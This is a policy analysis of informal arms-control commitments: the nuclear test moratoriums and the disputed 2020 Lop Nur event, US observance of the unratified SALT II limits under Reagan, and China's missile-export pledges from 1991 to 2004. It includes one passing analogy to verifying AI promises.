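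Washington has another selfish reason not to resume testing. It has the most test data and the best simulations, so a general return to testing would help its rivals catch up. Experts quoted in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed. The United States would therefore have good reason to keep its moratorium even if no voter or ally cared.

China's position is harder to explain this way. Rombach and Rusten both think that China, which has conducted only 45 tests, would gain most if all countries resumed testing. Yet it has not openly tested since 1996. Rusten considers it extremely unlikely that China would break the taboo while the United States and Russia respect it. An open test would anger many of the governments whose support Beijing seeks, and it would give Washington an excuse to test too. These consequences could well explain China's restraint, but no published Chinese record shows leaders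 weighing them.

### Voters, treaty partners and the law

Public opposition probably did more to start the halt than to preserve it. People who lived downwind of the old sites still campaign. Tina Cordova, whose organisation represents families exposed to the first atomic test in New Mexico, told the UN General Assembly in August 2026 that five generations of her family had suffered from cancer. Rombach expects little support for new tests in Nevada, a swing state, and notes that nobody knows how well Las Vegas's newer towers would withstand the shaking. But no president since 1992 has set a date for a test, so we can only guess how large the protests would be.

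Chinese citizens have had less influence. In 1985, Uyghur students demonstrated against testing in Xinjiang, their home region, but the government continued testing there for another eleven years. Foreign protests also had limited effect. When France resumed tests in the Pacific in 1995, it faced riots in Tahiti and boycotts of its wine, but still carried out six of the eight tests it had planned.

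States without nuclear weapons had a better bargaining position at least once, in 1995, when members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had to decide how long to extend it. Under the treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, most countries gave up nuclear weapons while the five recognised nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament. Its initial term was 25 years. The nuclear powers badly wanted to make the treaty permanent, so the other members could ask for something in return. *Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) reports that members made it permanent as part of a package that included a commitment to complete a test ban by 1996.

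China tested four days after the conference agreed to the extension, and again that August. But the package set a deadline, and China finished its tests before signing the treaty in September 1996.

Since then, the states without nuclear weapons have had less to bargain with. They cannot take back the permanent extension of the NPT. They could leave the treaty, but this would frighten their own neighbours as much as it would punish Washington or Beijing. Rusten warns that new tests could help unravel the treaty. The nuclear powers do not want more countries to get the bomb, so this risk gives them some reason to be careful even if no state threatens to leave.

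Treaty members also disagree about whom to blame. Before the NPT review conference of spring 2026, Mukhatzhanova and Alvira wrote that the Non-Aligned states, a large group of mostly developing countries, would not criticise China on the strength of American claims and were reluctant to criticise Russia, while European states hesitated to support wording aimed at the United States. The conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, according to SWP's *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* (2026). In 2025, 168 states voted for the annual UN resolution on the test ban. The United States voted against it for the first time and was the only state to do so, but there is little sign that this did Washington much harm.

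As signatories, both countries also have a legal duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention not to defeat the test ban treaty's object and purpose. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention, but it accepts many of its rules as customary law. In September 2016 the five recognised nuclear powers jointly stated that a nuclear test explosion would defeat the purpose of the test ban. Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) recounts that the UN Security Council took note of their view in a resolution that month. After that, none of the five could easily argue that even one test was compatible with its signature.

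A US president could still end the duty with a letter. In 2025 the United States told the UN that it was "not currently pursuing" ratification, but it did not say that it would never join. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 but remains a signatory, so Article 18 still applies to it. No government is known to have decided against testing because of this duty. Its clearest use has been in accusations. In 2026 the State Department charged China with violating its obligations as a signatory, relying on a rule that also binds the United States.

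The treaty also produced a working detection network before it had any legal force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs the International Monitoring System, with 307 of its planned 337 facilities in operation in early 2026. The facilities detect tremors, record sound in the oceans and the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles. CTBTO (2026) reports that the network detected all six North Korean tests. Its planners wanted it to reliably detect explosions above one kiloton, and it can do so down to about 500 tons. Any test much larger than that would be public knowledge within hours, and all the other pressures depend on that. Both countries help pay for the network, though Washington had not yet paid its 2026 contribution when Rombach wrote in August.

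### Trump's announcement of October 2025

In 2020, during Trump's first term, some American officials discussed breaking the moratorium with a nuclear test to push Russia and China into arms control talks. Experts and other White House officials quickly dismissed the idea as impractical.

On 29 October 2025, shortly before meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea, Trump wrote that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions. He may have meant tests of missiles and other delivery systems, since Vladimir Putin had just announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo. The Department of War also does not carry out nuclear test explosions, which are the responsibility of the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy.

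Within days, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the tests would involve no nuclear explosions. But Trump also told *60 Minutes* that Russia and China were secretly testing deep underground and that "we're gonna test also", as quoted in TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*. His remark sounds more like a reference to explosions than to missile launches.

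Putin ordered his military to draw up options for resuming tests, while his spokesman said Russia would keep its moratorium unless the United States broke its own. China restated its commitment and urged Washington to do the same. The head of the CTBTO, Robert Floyd, later told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that a test by any major nuclear power could set off a "domino effect".

More than a year later, the United States had not carried out a nuclear explosion, although it had had time to prepare a simple one. A Clinton-era directive cited by Rombach allows six to ten months for a basic test with few instruments, 24 to 36 months for a fully instrumented one, and up to five years for tests of new weapon designs. In September 2026 Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for the test ban, said that the administration had taken no active steps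 towards an explosive test that year, but he believed that the White House was still exploring its options (*The CTBT at 30*, 2026).

The episode is useful evidence because a president seemed to want to break the promise, yet the United States kept it. The public record does not show who, if anyone, talked him out of it. The energy secretary, whose department runs the weapons laboratories, issued the correction before protests or diplomacy had much time to build. That fits the view that the United States has little technical use for a test. It fits less well with the idea that allies or voters held Trump back, though officials may have expected trouble from both.

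The administration has not ruled out explosive nuclear tests. At a Senate hearing just before Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026, Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada asked Wright to commit to conducting none. He declined, saying the decision "comes down to the commander in chief", as CNDP's *US Senate warns of China's nuclear capabilities hours before Xi Trump summit* reports. Kimball says there is substantial opposition to testing in Congress and among the public, but gives no figures.

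### The tremor of June 2020

American suspicion of China predates Trump's announcement. In 2019 the State Department said that China had probably carried out several weapons-related tests or experiments the year before. In its 2020 report, the department complained that China had blocked the CTBTO's access to data from seismic stations in China, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*.

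On 6 February 2026 Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno went much further, telling a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. He said China had hidden the blast by decoupling, which means setting off a device inside a large underground cavity. The air in the cavity absorbs much of the shock before it reaches the rock, so distant instruments record a much smaller event.

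Assistant Secretary Christopher Yeaw presented the evidence later that month. A monitoring station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event, which he said was probably an explosion at China's Lop Nur test site and was unlike an earthquake or a mining blast. Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) puts the station more than 450 miles from the site and reports that ten known Chinese tests there between 1990 and 1996 measured between 4.9 and 6.5. Each whole step in magnitude means waves ten times larger, so even the weakest of those tests produced waves roughly 140 times as large as the recorded event's.

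CTBTO (2026) reports two very small events 12 seconds apart, far below the level of about 500 tons at which its system can identify a nuclear test. Floyd said nobody could assess the cause with confidence from these data alone. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Norwegian seismological foundation NORSAR also detected a signal. The signal had some features of an explosion, but an earthquake can look similar when only one good station records it. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

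The estimated size depends on whether a cavity muffled the blast. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies of Sciences, which found that decoupling in hard rock reduces the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. (In salt the best recorded factor was 70, but China tested at Lop Nur in granite and other rock.) The State Department put the yield at about 10 tons on the assumption that nothing had muffled it. Multiplying by 20 and by 40 gives Rombach's range for a muffled blast:

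| Explosion | Energy, as an equivalent weight of TNT |
|---|---|
| Nuclear energy released in a US subcritical test | About 0.1 milligrams |
| June 2020 event, if nothing muffled it | About 10 tons |
| June 2020 event, if it took place in a rock cavity | 200 to 400 tons |
| Smallest blast the network can reliably identify, if unmuffled | 500 to 1,000 tons |
| Hiroshima bomb | About 15,000 tons |

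Rombach concludes that Germany should take seriously the possibility that China broke the ban in June 2020, and possibly at other times. He thinks the second tremor was the cavity collapsing after the blast. A yield of 200 to 400 tons would be too large for the conventional explosions that countries lawfully use in weapons research, and unusually large for a safety test. He thinks China was more likely testing a warhead design, perhaps for small battlefield weapons that it could use in a war over Taiwan. He also finds it suspicious that Beijing has denied the charge without offering a convincing alternative explanation.

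His argument depends heavily on a cavity having muffled the blast. Without one, the blast could have come from 10 tons of ordinary explosives, and its yield would not point to a nuclear device. His main evidence for a cavity is the double tremor, but the CTBTO's estimated locations for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart. A blast and the collapse it caused would have happened in the same place. Locations for such weak events are rough, so the distance does not rule out his reading, but it does not support it either. Rombach places the event beneath the test site, whereas Rusten puts the CTBTO's locations more than 100 kilometres from the site's northern edge.

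The other evidence is also inconclusive. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found no sign of a test in images from that day. But images from 2020 to 2024 show China building tunnels, roads and explosives stores at the site. According to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), the analyst Tong Zhao takes the accusation seriously partly because of this construction and partly because secret intelligence may support it. Yeaw declined to say whether the US government had such intelligence. The construction alone proves little, because similar work is under way at the American and Russian sites.

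China called the accusation "completely groundless" and said that Washington was inventing a pretext for its own tests. Its ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, pointed out that Floyd had first said the network detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). That was accurate but a weak defence, because the network could not have identified a test of the size that the United States alleged. China and Russia had also turned down an invitation from the Biden administration to send observers to the Nevada site. However, China's silence about the tremors is weak evidence of guilt, because it is secretive about nearly everything in its nuclear programme.

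A small Chinese test is possible but unproven on the public evidence. Rombach thinks the accusation might still give the United States a legal reason under the 1992 law to end its moratorium and resume testing. He advises against doing so because China and Russia would gain more from new tests than the United States would.

### What the halt cannot prevent

The moratoriums have prevented large, open tests by both countries. The United States seems to refrain mainly out of self-interest, because its weapons laboratories do not need explosive tests and a US test would invite other countries to follow. Outside pressure had more influence at the beginning, when protesters made testing unpopular and the NPT's members demanded a test ban treaty in exchange for making the NPT permanent. The diplomatic damage from an open test probably still matters to China, which has more to learn from testing.

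None of this applies to a test that nobody can identify. DiNanno claimed that China's army hid its tests because it knew they violated the ban. If he is right, the ban's legal and diplomatic weight led China to test in secret and at low yields, but did not stop it. China cannot easily prove its innocence if the claim is false. Anyone checking AI promises would face the same difficulty with conduct that leaves no clear trace.

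Small tests are also useful to weapons designers. According to the National Academies study that Liang cites, explosions below 100 tons can help with weapon safety and with simple low-yield weapons. Between 100 tons and one kiloton, a country can improve some warhead designs and prove that compact ones work. The network can detect smaller explosions where it has records of earlier blasts to compare, perhaps down to a few tons at a known test site, but setting off the explosion in a cavity can cancel that advantage.

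The test ban treaty would let members demand a short-notice, on-site inspection to resolve disputes like this one, but only once it is in force. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, proposed an arrangement that would not depend on the treaty taking effect. American, Russian and Chinese experts would bring radiation detectors to each other's subcritical experiments and count the neutrons released, which could show whether a chain reaction had sustained itself. The United States is also trying to improve detection from a distance. *U.S. Mimics “Decoupled” Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reported on 1 October that the country had set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn what a muffled nuclear test looks like.

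American and Chinese officials may have begun to discuss visiting each other's nuclear facilities. CNN reported in October that the two sides had talked informally about the idea and that Washington was open to including test sites. One source said the Chinese had raised the idea first, according to Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*. Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning denied that any such discussion was taking place, the Russian news service Vesti reported. The declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued in Shenzhen promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, and The Korea Times' account, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), mentions no pledge on testing.

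Visits with detectors could make future experiments easier to trust if each country opened every site where it might test. The visits probably would not settle what happened in June 2020, because physical evidence becomes harder to interpret over time.

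## US observance of the unratified SALT II limits, 1979 to 1986

President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979 to cap the missiles and bombers each country could use to strike the other. Ronald Reagan campaigned against the treaty in 1980, observed its limits for nearly six years as president, and then deliberately broke one of them. The US government has since declassified minutes of meetings where his advisers argued about the limits, including meetings held when he was tempted to stop observing them.

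### The limits and the vote that never came

The treaty mainly counted launchers, meaning missile silos, submarine launch tubes and heavy bombers. It set lower limits for missiles that carry several warheads and can send each to a different target.

| What counted | Limit for each side |
|---|---|
| All long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981 |
| Multiple-warhead missiles, plus bombers carrying long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 |
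| Multiple-warhead missiles on land and at sea | 1,200 |
| Multiple-warhead missiles on land | 820 |

The treaty also limited each side to one new type of land-based long-range missile and barred both from encoding missile-test data in ways that impeded verification. The Soviet Union declared 2,504 launchers and bombers at signing. It had to cut that number only if the treaty took effect, so American officials later treated 2,504 as the Soviet ceiling.

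The limits left plenty of room for growth. In *National Security Decision Directive 227*, his May 1986 order published by the Office of the Historian, Reagan complained that in 1979 the United States had about 1,050 launchers in the category capped at 1,200, and the Soviet Union about 750. The treaty limited the number of warheads on each missile but not the total. Soviet missile warheads rose from about 7,000 in 1979 to more than 9,000 in 1986.

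The full Senate never voted on SALT II. Its Armed Services Committee opposed the treaty 10 to 0. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter asked the Senate to put off its debate. He announced in 1980 that the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

In 1981 the Reagan administration told Moscow that it would not ratify SALT II. *Memorandum From Robert Linhard and Sven Kraemer*, written by two White House aides, explains that this notice ended even the legal duty the United States had as a signatory. From then on, the limits rested only on a political promise.

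### Why Reagan kept them

On 22 May 1981 Reagan asked his advisers what the Soviets could do that kept him from dropping SALT II immediately. Richard Allen, the national security adviser, said the rest of the world would conclude that Washington opposed the whole process of limiting arms. General David Jones, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the Soviets could quickly increase the number of warheads on their heaviest missile, the SS-18, from 10 to 20 or 30, and could deploy more missiles and bombers. The United States could do little to match them in the short run.

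In the same minutes (National Security Council, 1981), Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger replied that the Soviets were probably doing such things anyway, but acknowledged that the administration's own defence budget stayed within SALT II only "by chance". The promise therefore constrained the United States almost not at all that year, while the Joint Chiefs believed that it restrained the Soviet Union, whose production lines were busier.

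The officials agreed to say that they would do nothing to undercut existing agreements as long as the Soviet Union showed the same restraint. This pledge was looser than a promise to comply. Robert McFarlane, a later national security adviser, pointed out that the pledge might allow reversible steps that broke a provision (McFarlane, in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (McFarlane)*).

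Reagan formally announced the policy on 31 May 1982, when he and his allies faced large protest movements. NATO had decided in 1979 to station 572 new American missiles in Western Europe, starting in 1983, unless talks with Moscow made them unnecessary. The host governments needed their parliaments and voters to accept the missiles, which hundreds of thousands of people had marched against. In the United States, the nuclear freeze campaign called on both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people rallied in New York in June 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 to 149.

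Secretary of State Alexander Haig said the administration needed a dramatic proposal to reverse the peace movement's momentum, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* for April 1982. But he was referring to START, the new negotiations on reducing long-range weapons. At the same meeting, Reagan worried that any link between START and SALT would lead people to press him to ratify a treaty he thought was "lousy". The White House's *U.S. Approach to START Negotiations* (1982), a secret directive signed six days before the announcement, acknowledged that observing the limits invited the same argument for ratification.

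The freeze campaign probably made it politically harder for Reagan to look hostile to arms control, but there is little sign that it decided his policy on SALT II. Edwin Meese, who attended the 1981 and 1982 meetings, recalled in 1985 that the original decision had depended on the Joint Chiefs' view that the United States was better off with mutual restraint. The arrangement was therefore largely self-enforcing at first.

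### Trading old submarines for new ones

Until 1985 the United States stayed within the limits by scrapping old Titan missiles and Polaris submarines. Then the Navy prepared to send the *Alaska*, its seventh Trident submarine, to sea. The country was allowed 1,200 launchers for multiple-warhead missiles and already had 1,190: 550 on land, 496 on 31 Poseidon submarines with 16 tubes each, and 144 on six Tridents with 24 tubes each. The *Alaska* would bring the total to 1,214.

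| Step | Change | Multiple-warhead missile launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the *Alaska* | | 1,190 |
| The *Alaska* begins sea trials, 1985 | +24 | 1,214 |
| The Navy dismantles the Poseidon *Sam Rayburn* | −16 | 1,198 |
| The *Nevada*, the eighth Trident, begins sea trials, 1986 | +24 | 1,222 |
| The Navy retires two more Poseidons | −32 | 1,190 |

Retiring a Poseidon submarine removed about 160 warheads. The Navy had to dismantle the submarine's launch tubes under a procedure both governments had agreed to. Jack Matlock, the specialist on the Soviet Union on the National Security Council staff, wanted to keep the procedure because it was precise and easy to verify. If the Americans merely laid up a submarine without dismantling its tubes, he expected the Soviets to cut corners when they dismantled their own weapons (Matlock, in *Memorandum From Jack Matlock of the National Security Council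 Staff*).

### The decision of June 1985

The *Alaska* forced Reagan to choose between giving up the *Sam Rayburn* and breaking the limit. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* for 3 June records five options that his advisers gave him. Weinberger wanted to replace SALT with restraint on terms the United States would set for itself. Secretary of State George Shultz thought abandoning the limits would be a great error, because the Soviets had open production lines and could expand faster.

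General John Vessey, who had succeeded Jones as chairman, said keeping or removing the old Poseidons would make little difference to the outcome of a war. The Joint Chiefs did not clearly favour any option, and Vessey called the choice largely political. Reagan wrote in his diary that day, "frankly I dont have the answer yet."

Three days later, NATO foreign ministers met near Lisbon. A British official said the ministers agreed that the United States should keep the limits even if the Soviet Union did not, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Allies Call on U.S. to Retain SALT II* (1985). British Foreign Secretary Geoffrey Howe reportedly urged Shultz not to give Moscow a propaganda advantage. Shultz had already cabled the allies' concerns to Washington. The Senate had voted 90 to 5 that week to ask Reagan to continue the policy.

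Congress had more direct leverage than the allies because it decided how many new missiles the Pentagon could buy. An options paper held by the Reagan Library warned that the United States would take the blame at home and abroad for destroying arms control, and that Congress might begin legislating limits itself.

On 10 June Reagan announced that the Navy would dismantle the submarine. In his message to Congress, he wrote that the policy "recognizes the recent views of the Congress" (Reagan, 1985).

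Outside pressure may well have changed this decision. The president was undecided, the Joint Chiefs had no strong preference, and both the allies and the Senate had just told him what they wanted. But fear of a Soviet build-up was also a reason to keep observing the limits. Matlock argued in one memo that the Soviets could break out of the limits much faster than the United States could, and that the European and eventually the American public would blame Washington if they did. McFarlane wrote on the memo that he agreed. These records do not show which argument persuaded Reagan.

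### The 131st bomber

The question arose again in the spring of 1986 because of the *Nevada*. By then American officials had three main complaints about Soviet conduct. They said the SS-25 was a second new type of land-based missile, when SALT II allowed only one. They also objected to Soviet encoding of missile-test data, and said that a large radar near Krasnoyarsk violated a separate treaty on missile defences. The Soviet government denied the violations, but admitted in 1989 that the radar had violated the treaty.

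The Soviet record on the numerical limits was better. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the US arms control agency, said in March that the Soviets were about 32 launchers over the overall ceiling, roughly the number carried by two Poseidon submarines (the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Planning Group Meeting*). The Soviets were still dismantling multiple-warhead missiles to make room for new ones. John Whitehead, Shultz's deputy, argued that breaching the limits would give Moscow an excuse to observe none of them.

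At the same meeting, Weinberger proposed keeping two old Poseidon submarines instead of dismantling them, which would have broken the limits in May. Reagan asked why anyone would want a submarine "on its last legs". Admiral William Crowe, Vessey's successor, told Reagan in April that SALT would be irrelevant if Congress paid for the new weapons. Crowe wanted the president in the best position to get that money, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* for that month.

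John Poindexter, by then the national security adviser, offered Reagan a compromise. The Navy would dismantle the two Poseidons, which it had planned to retire anyway. The Air Force would then break a different limit, 1,320 launchers and bombers with cruise missiles combined, when it equipped its 131st B-52 with cruise missiles late in the year. Retiring the Poseidons would leave 1,190 launchers, so the 130th such bomber would bring the total to exactly 1,320.

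*Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)* gave political reasons for the delay. Poindexter thought that breaking the limits without a strong military reason would make it far harder to get help from Congress and the allies. Washington needed the allies to keep supporting the new missiles in Europe, Reagan's missile defence programme and the American position in the arms talks. Poindexter admitted that his plan would "kick the can down the road", but he expected to have better economic and military arguments in November.

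Reagan sent envoys to present the tentative decision to the allies, but reporters got the story first. Two of Vice President George Bush's aides wrote that the Soviets could hardly return to compliance in time, so the November breach was already "a foregone conclusion" (Gregg and Watson, *Memorandum From the Vice President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Gregg)*). On 23 April Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and Howe met separately with the American envoy Paul Nitze. A British minister told Parliament that both had said all parties needed to adhere to SALT II (Hansard 1986).

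The consultations did not soften the policy. The April draft, the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 222*, said that Reagan could not prudently continue dismantling weapons if Moscow failed to meet his conditions. In the final version, he also declared that the United States would no longer base its forces on SALT standards. He announced the decision on 27 May, which gave the Soviets a few months to change his mind.

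Allied foreign ministers objected at a NATO meeting in Halifax, Canada, later that week. Howe said the treaty was worth keeping despite its shortcomings, and Canada's Joe Clark hoped that Reagan's announcement would not be the last word. Shultz replied that Reagan had considered and discounted their views before announcing his decision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., NATO Agree to Disagree on SALT II*. The ministers' joint statement did not mention SALT II.

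Congress came closer to stopping Reagan from exceeding the limits. In August 1986 the House voted to deny money for weapons above the main SALT II limits, the one measure that could have forced him to comply. House leaders dropped the provision in October to avoid weakening him just before he met Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik.

Reagan and his advisers met again on 25 November, when the 131st bomber was ready. According to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* for that day, they discussed retiring more Poseidons to stay close to the limits. Weinberger said the Navy could not dismantle them for another year and that obeying Congress would not bring the Pentagon any more money. Shultz, who had defended the numerical limits in the spring, now said, "SALT is behind us." Reagan asked about allied leaders facing elections but also said he had never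 liked SALT. The Air Force put the bomber into service on 28 November.

### A decision delayed

In 1986 the allies probably delayed the breach by about six months at most. Weinberger would have broken the limits in May, and Poindexter's memo shows that the likely reaction from allies and Congress was one reason to wait. Another was the age of the two submarines that the *Nevada* required Reagan to scrap, which he cited in November when he recalled the spring decision. If they had been newer, he might not have waited.

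The allies also had less to bargain with because they had begun accepting the new American missiles in late 1983. They could still have caused problems for Washington, but in these records no allied government threatened to send missiles back or to withdraw support in the arms talks. By November, the prospect of allied criticism had become a reason to hurry. The American ambassador to NATO wanted the bomber deployed before 11 December to avoid problems with the allies, and Shultz preferred defending a step already taken to having them attack a decision Reagan had not yet made.

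The allies' influence was probably greater in June 1985, when Reagan gave up a submarine while still undecided about the policy, but even then the sacrifice was small. No record here shows that an ally's request led him to give up a weapon the Joint Chiefs considered important.

### After the limits

In place of the SALT II limits, Reagan promised not to deploy more launchers or missile warheads than the Soviet Union, provided the threat did not change significantly. In October 1986 the Joint Chiefs judged several other forms of restraint militarily sufficient, including a mutual cut of 500 missile warheads, but they assumed that the new American weapons would go ahead (Kraemer and Linhard, in *Memorandum From Sven Kraemer and Robert Linhard*).

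The 131st bomber equipped with cruise missiles put the United States one above the 1,320 limit. Weinberger planned to equip 194 B-52s, which would have put the total 64 above the limit if nothing else changed. Crowe said in November that the Soviets were already well above 2,504 launchers, but he gave no figure.

A clearer comparison comes from data on their September 1990 forces that the two governments later exchanged for the START I treaty. The comparison is approximate because START counted some weapons, especially bombers, differently from SALT II.

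| | SALT II limit | United States, 1990 | Soviet Union, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All launchers and heavy bombers | 2,250 (2,504 for the Soviets in practice) | 2,246 | 2,500 |
| Multiple-warhead missiles on land and at sea | 1,200 | 1,222 | 1,200 |
| Multiple-warhead missiles on land | 820 | 550 | 744 |
| Missile warheads | No total limit | 8,210 | 9,416 |

Nearly four years after Reagan abandoned the limits, the United States was 22 launchers above the 1,200 limit. It was further above the 1,320 limit because it had many more than 130 bombers with cruise missiles. The Soviet Union was exactly at 1,200. It had added few missile warheads since 1986, although a 1985 estimate was that without SALT it could add 4,000 more warheads than the United States by 1990 (the Los Angeles Times' *President Criticized, Praised for Compliance on SALT*).

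The Soviet surge that Jones had feared in 1981 never came. The START talks and a weak economy both gave Moscow reason to hold back. In March 1986, Reagan told his advisers that the Soviets had more to gain economically from restraint. He said he had learned this from talking with Gorbachev in Geneva.

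## China's promises to limit missile exports, 1991 to 2004

From 1991, China promised the United States several times to limit its exports of missiles and missile technology. It offered to follow the standards of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal group of supplier states that China has never joined. Missile parts, which are shipped in crates, are easier to hide than the silos and submarines covered by the SALT II promise. The two governments argued for years about what the shipments contained and whether China's promises covered them.

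### The rules China agreed to follow

Western governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987. Its members apply common guidelines to a common list of goods, known as the annex. The guidelines are strictest for complete missiles that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, which members refuse to export by default. Members also control parts and production technology. *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan 2015) notes that the group has no legal authority.

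The penalties came from a 1990 American law requiring the president to sanction foreign firms that knowingly sell controlled missile goods to countries outside the regime. But the president decides whether the evidence is good enough, and can waive the penalties.

Chinese officials disliked the regime because they had no part in writing its rules, and because the rules restricted missiles but not the strike aircraft that the United States sold. Missiles were the one kind of weapon in which Chinese firms had an edge. This opposition hardened during the 1990s, according to *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros 2002), a dissertation based partly on interviews with Chinese and American officials.

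| Date | What China promised | What the two sides later disputed | What Washington gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1991 to February 1992 | To follow the MTCR's guidelines | Whether they covered the M-11 missile | Lifted the 1991 sanctions |
| October 1994 | To export no ground-to-ground missile inherently able to carry 500 kg for 300 km | Parts and production technology | Lifted the 1993 sanctions |
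| June 1998 | To prevent exports that could help India or Pakistan build nuclear-capable missiles | Which missiles were nuclear-capable | A public statement on Taiwan |
| November 2000 | To help no country develop such missiles, and to publish export controls | Contracts signed earlier | Waived sanctions and resumed satellite licensing |

### Why satellites became the inducement

In the early 1980s the Chinese government cut its military orders and told arms makers to find other income. The First Academy, a state rocket institute, tried to sell satellite launches. By mid-1984 it had found no customers, so it began developing the M-9, a missile with a range of 600 km, purely for export. Another part of the same industry designed the smaller M-11, which it advertised as able to carry 800 kg for 290 km. By mid-1988 Syria had made a down payment for M-9s, and Pakistan seemed close to a deal for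 M-11s.

US officials were already alarmed to discover that China's army had sold about 30 older, longer-range missiles to Saudi Arabia. In September 1988 Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci went to Beijing, where the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping gave him a vague assurance of restraint. Carlucci told Deng that the Reagan administration was ready to let American-made satellites fly on Chinese rockets. A Chinese launch cost satellite makers $15 million to $30 million, well below American and European prices. The administration hoped launch fees would replace China's income from missile sales.

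At those prices, China would have needed 100 to 200 launches to match the roughly $3 billion that its army reportedly earned from the Saudi sale. But in that sale the army was clearing out missiles it was about to retire. Medeiros judges that for the rocket makers, launches became more profitable than most missile deals and certainly less risky.

After the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, the United States banned satellite exports to China. The president could waive the ban, which gave Washington leverage over China each time a company wanted to launch a satellite there. In December 1989, President George H. W. Bush allowed three satellite exports after China said it had no plans to sell medium-range missiles in the Middle East, apart from its sale to Saudi Arabia. Australia had also lobbied for the launches, so the missile promise was not his only reason.

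### The M-11 disputes

In mid-1990 American intelligence detected that China had sold Pakistan an M-11 training missile and a launcher. In June 1991 President Bush imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies and stopped approving satellite exports. Secretary of State James Baker went to Beijing that November and offered to lift the sanctions. He announced that China intended to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) and that this covered both the M-9 and the M-11. China itself said only that it "may consider observing" them. It did not put the promise in writing until February 1992, after Bush had personally asked Premier Li Peng for a letter. Washington then lifted the sanctions. Baker later acknowledged that the promise probably did not cover the M-11.

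Medeiros thinks the sanctions were critical to this result, but he also points to politics in Beijing. Deng was trying to revive economic reform over the opposition of conservatives who wanted to confront the West, and an agreement with Baker helped him show that his approach worked. The sanctions might have achieved less if Deng had not needed an agreement for domestic reasons.

China cancelled the Syrian sale and apparently held back the M-11s for most of 1992. In September Bush, who was well behind in his re-election campaign, approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. Beijing regarded this as a breach of America's 1982 promise to gradually reduce arms sales to Taiwan. In November China delivered 34 M-11s to Pakistan, according to later testimony by Gordon Oehler, a former head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center. Medeiros thinks the delivery was probably retaliation, and the timing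 fits. China also had an existing contract with Pakistan and a plausible argument that its promise did not apply.

In August 1993 the Clinton administration imposed sanctions over China's transfer of M-11 missile parts. The State Department said it could not establish that China had shipped complete missiles, though the CIA believed it had. China threatened to reconsider its promise and refused further talks. In December President Clinton approved a supercomputer sale, and his administration exempted commercial communications satellites from missile sanctions, allowing two more exports.

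China resumed talks in January 1994, but they made little progress. China proposed a settlement only that autumn, after Clinton had stopped tying its trade status to human rights. The satellites seem to have been enough to restart talks but not to secure an agreement, which required the whole relationship to improve.

In the October 1994 statement, China did close one gap by accepting that a missile's "inherent capability" mattered, regardless of the range and payload its maker advertised. The M-11 could carry 800 kg for 290 km and could fly farther with 500 kg, so it now clearly fell under the ban.

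### From missiles to missile factories

Medeiros finds that China exported no more complete missiles of the restricted class after the M-11 delivery. Chinese firms instead sold the means to make them. They reportedly gave Pakistan blueprints and equipment for a factory near Rawalpindi that could produce a Pakistani version of the M-11. They also supplied Iran with machine tools, gyroscopes and test equipment for a missile with a range of 180 km. The MTCR did not cover missiles that small, but Iran may have used the same equipment for larger ones.

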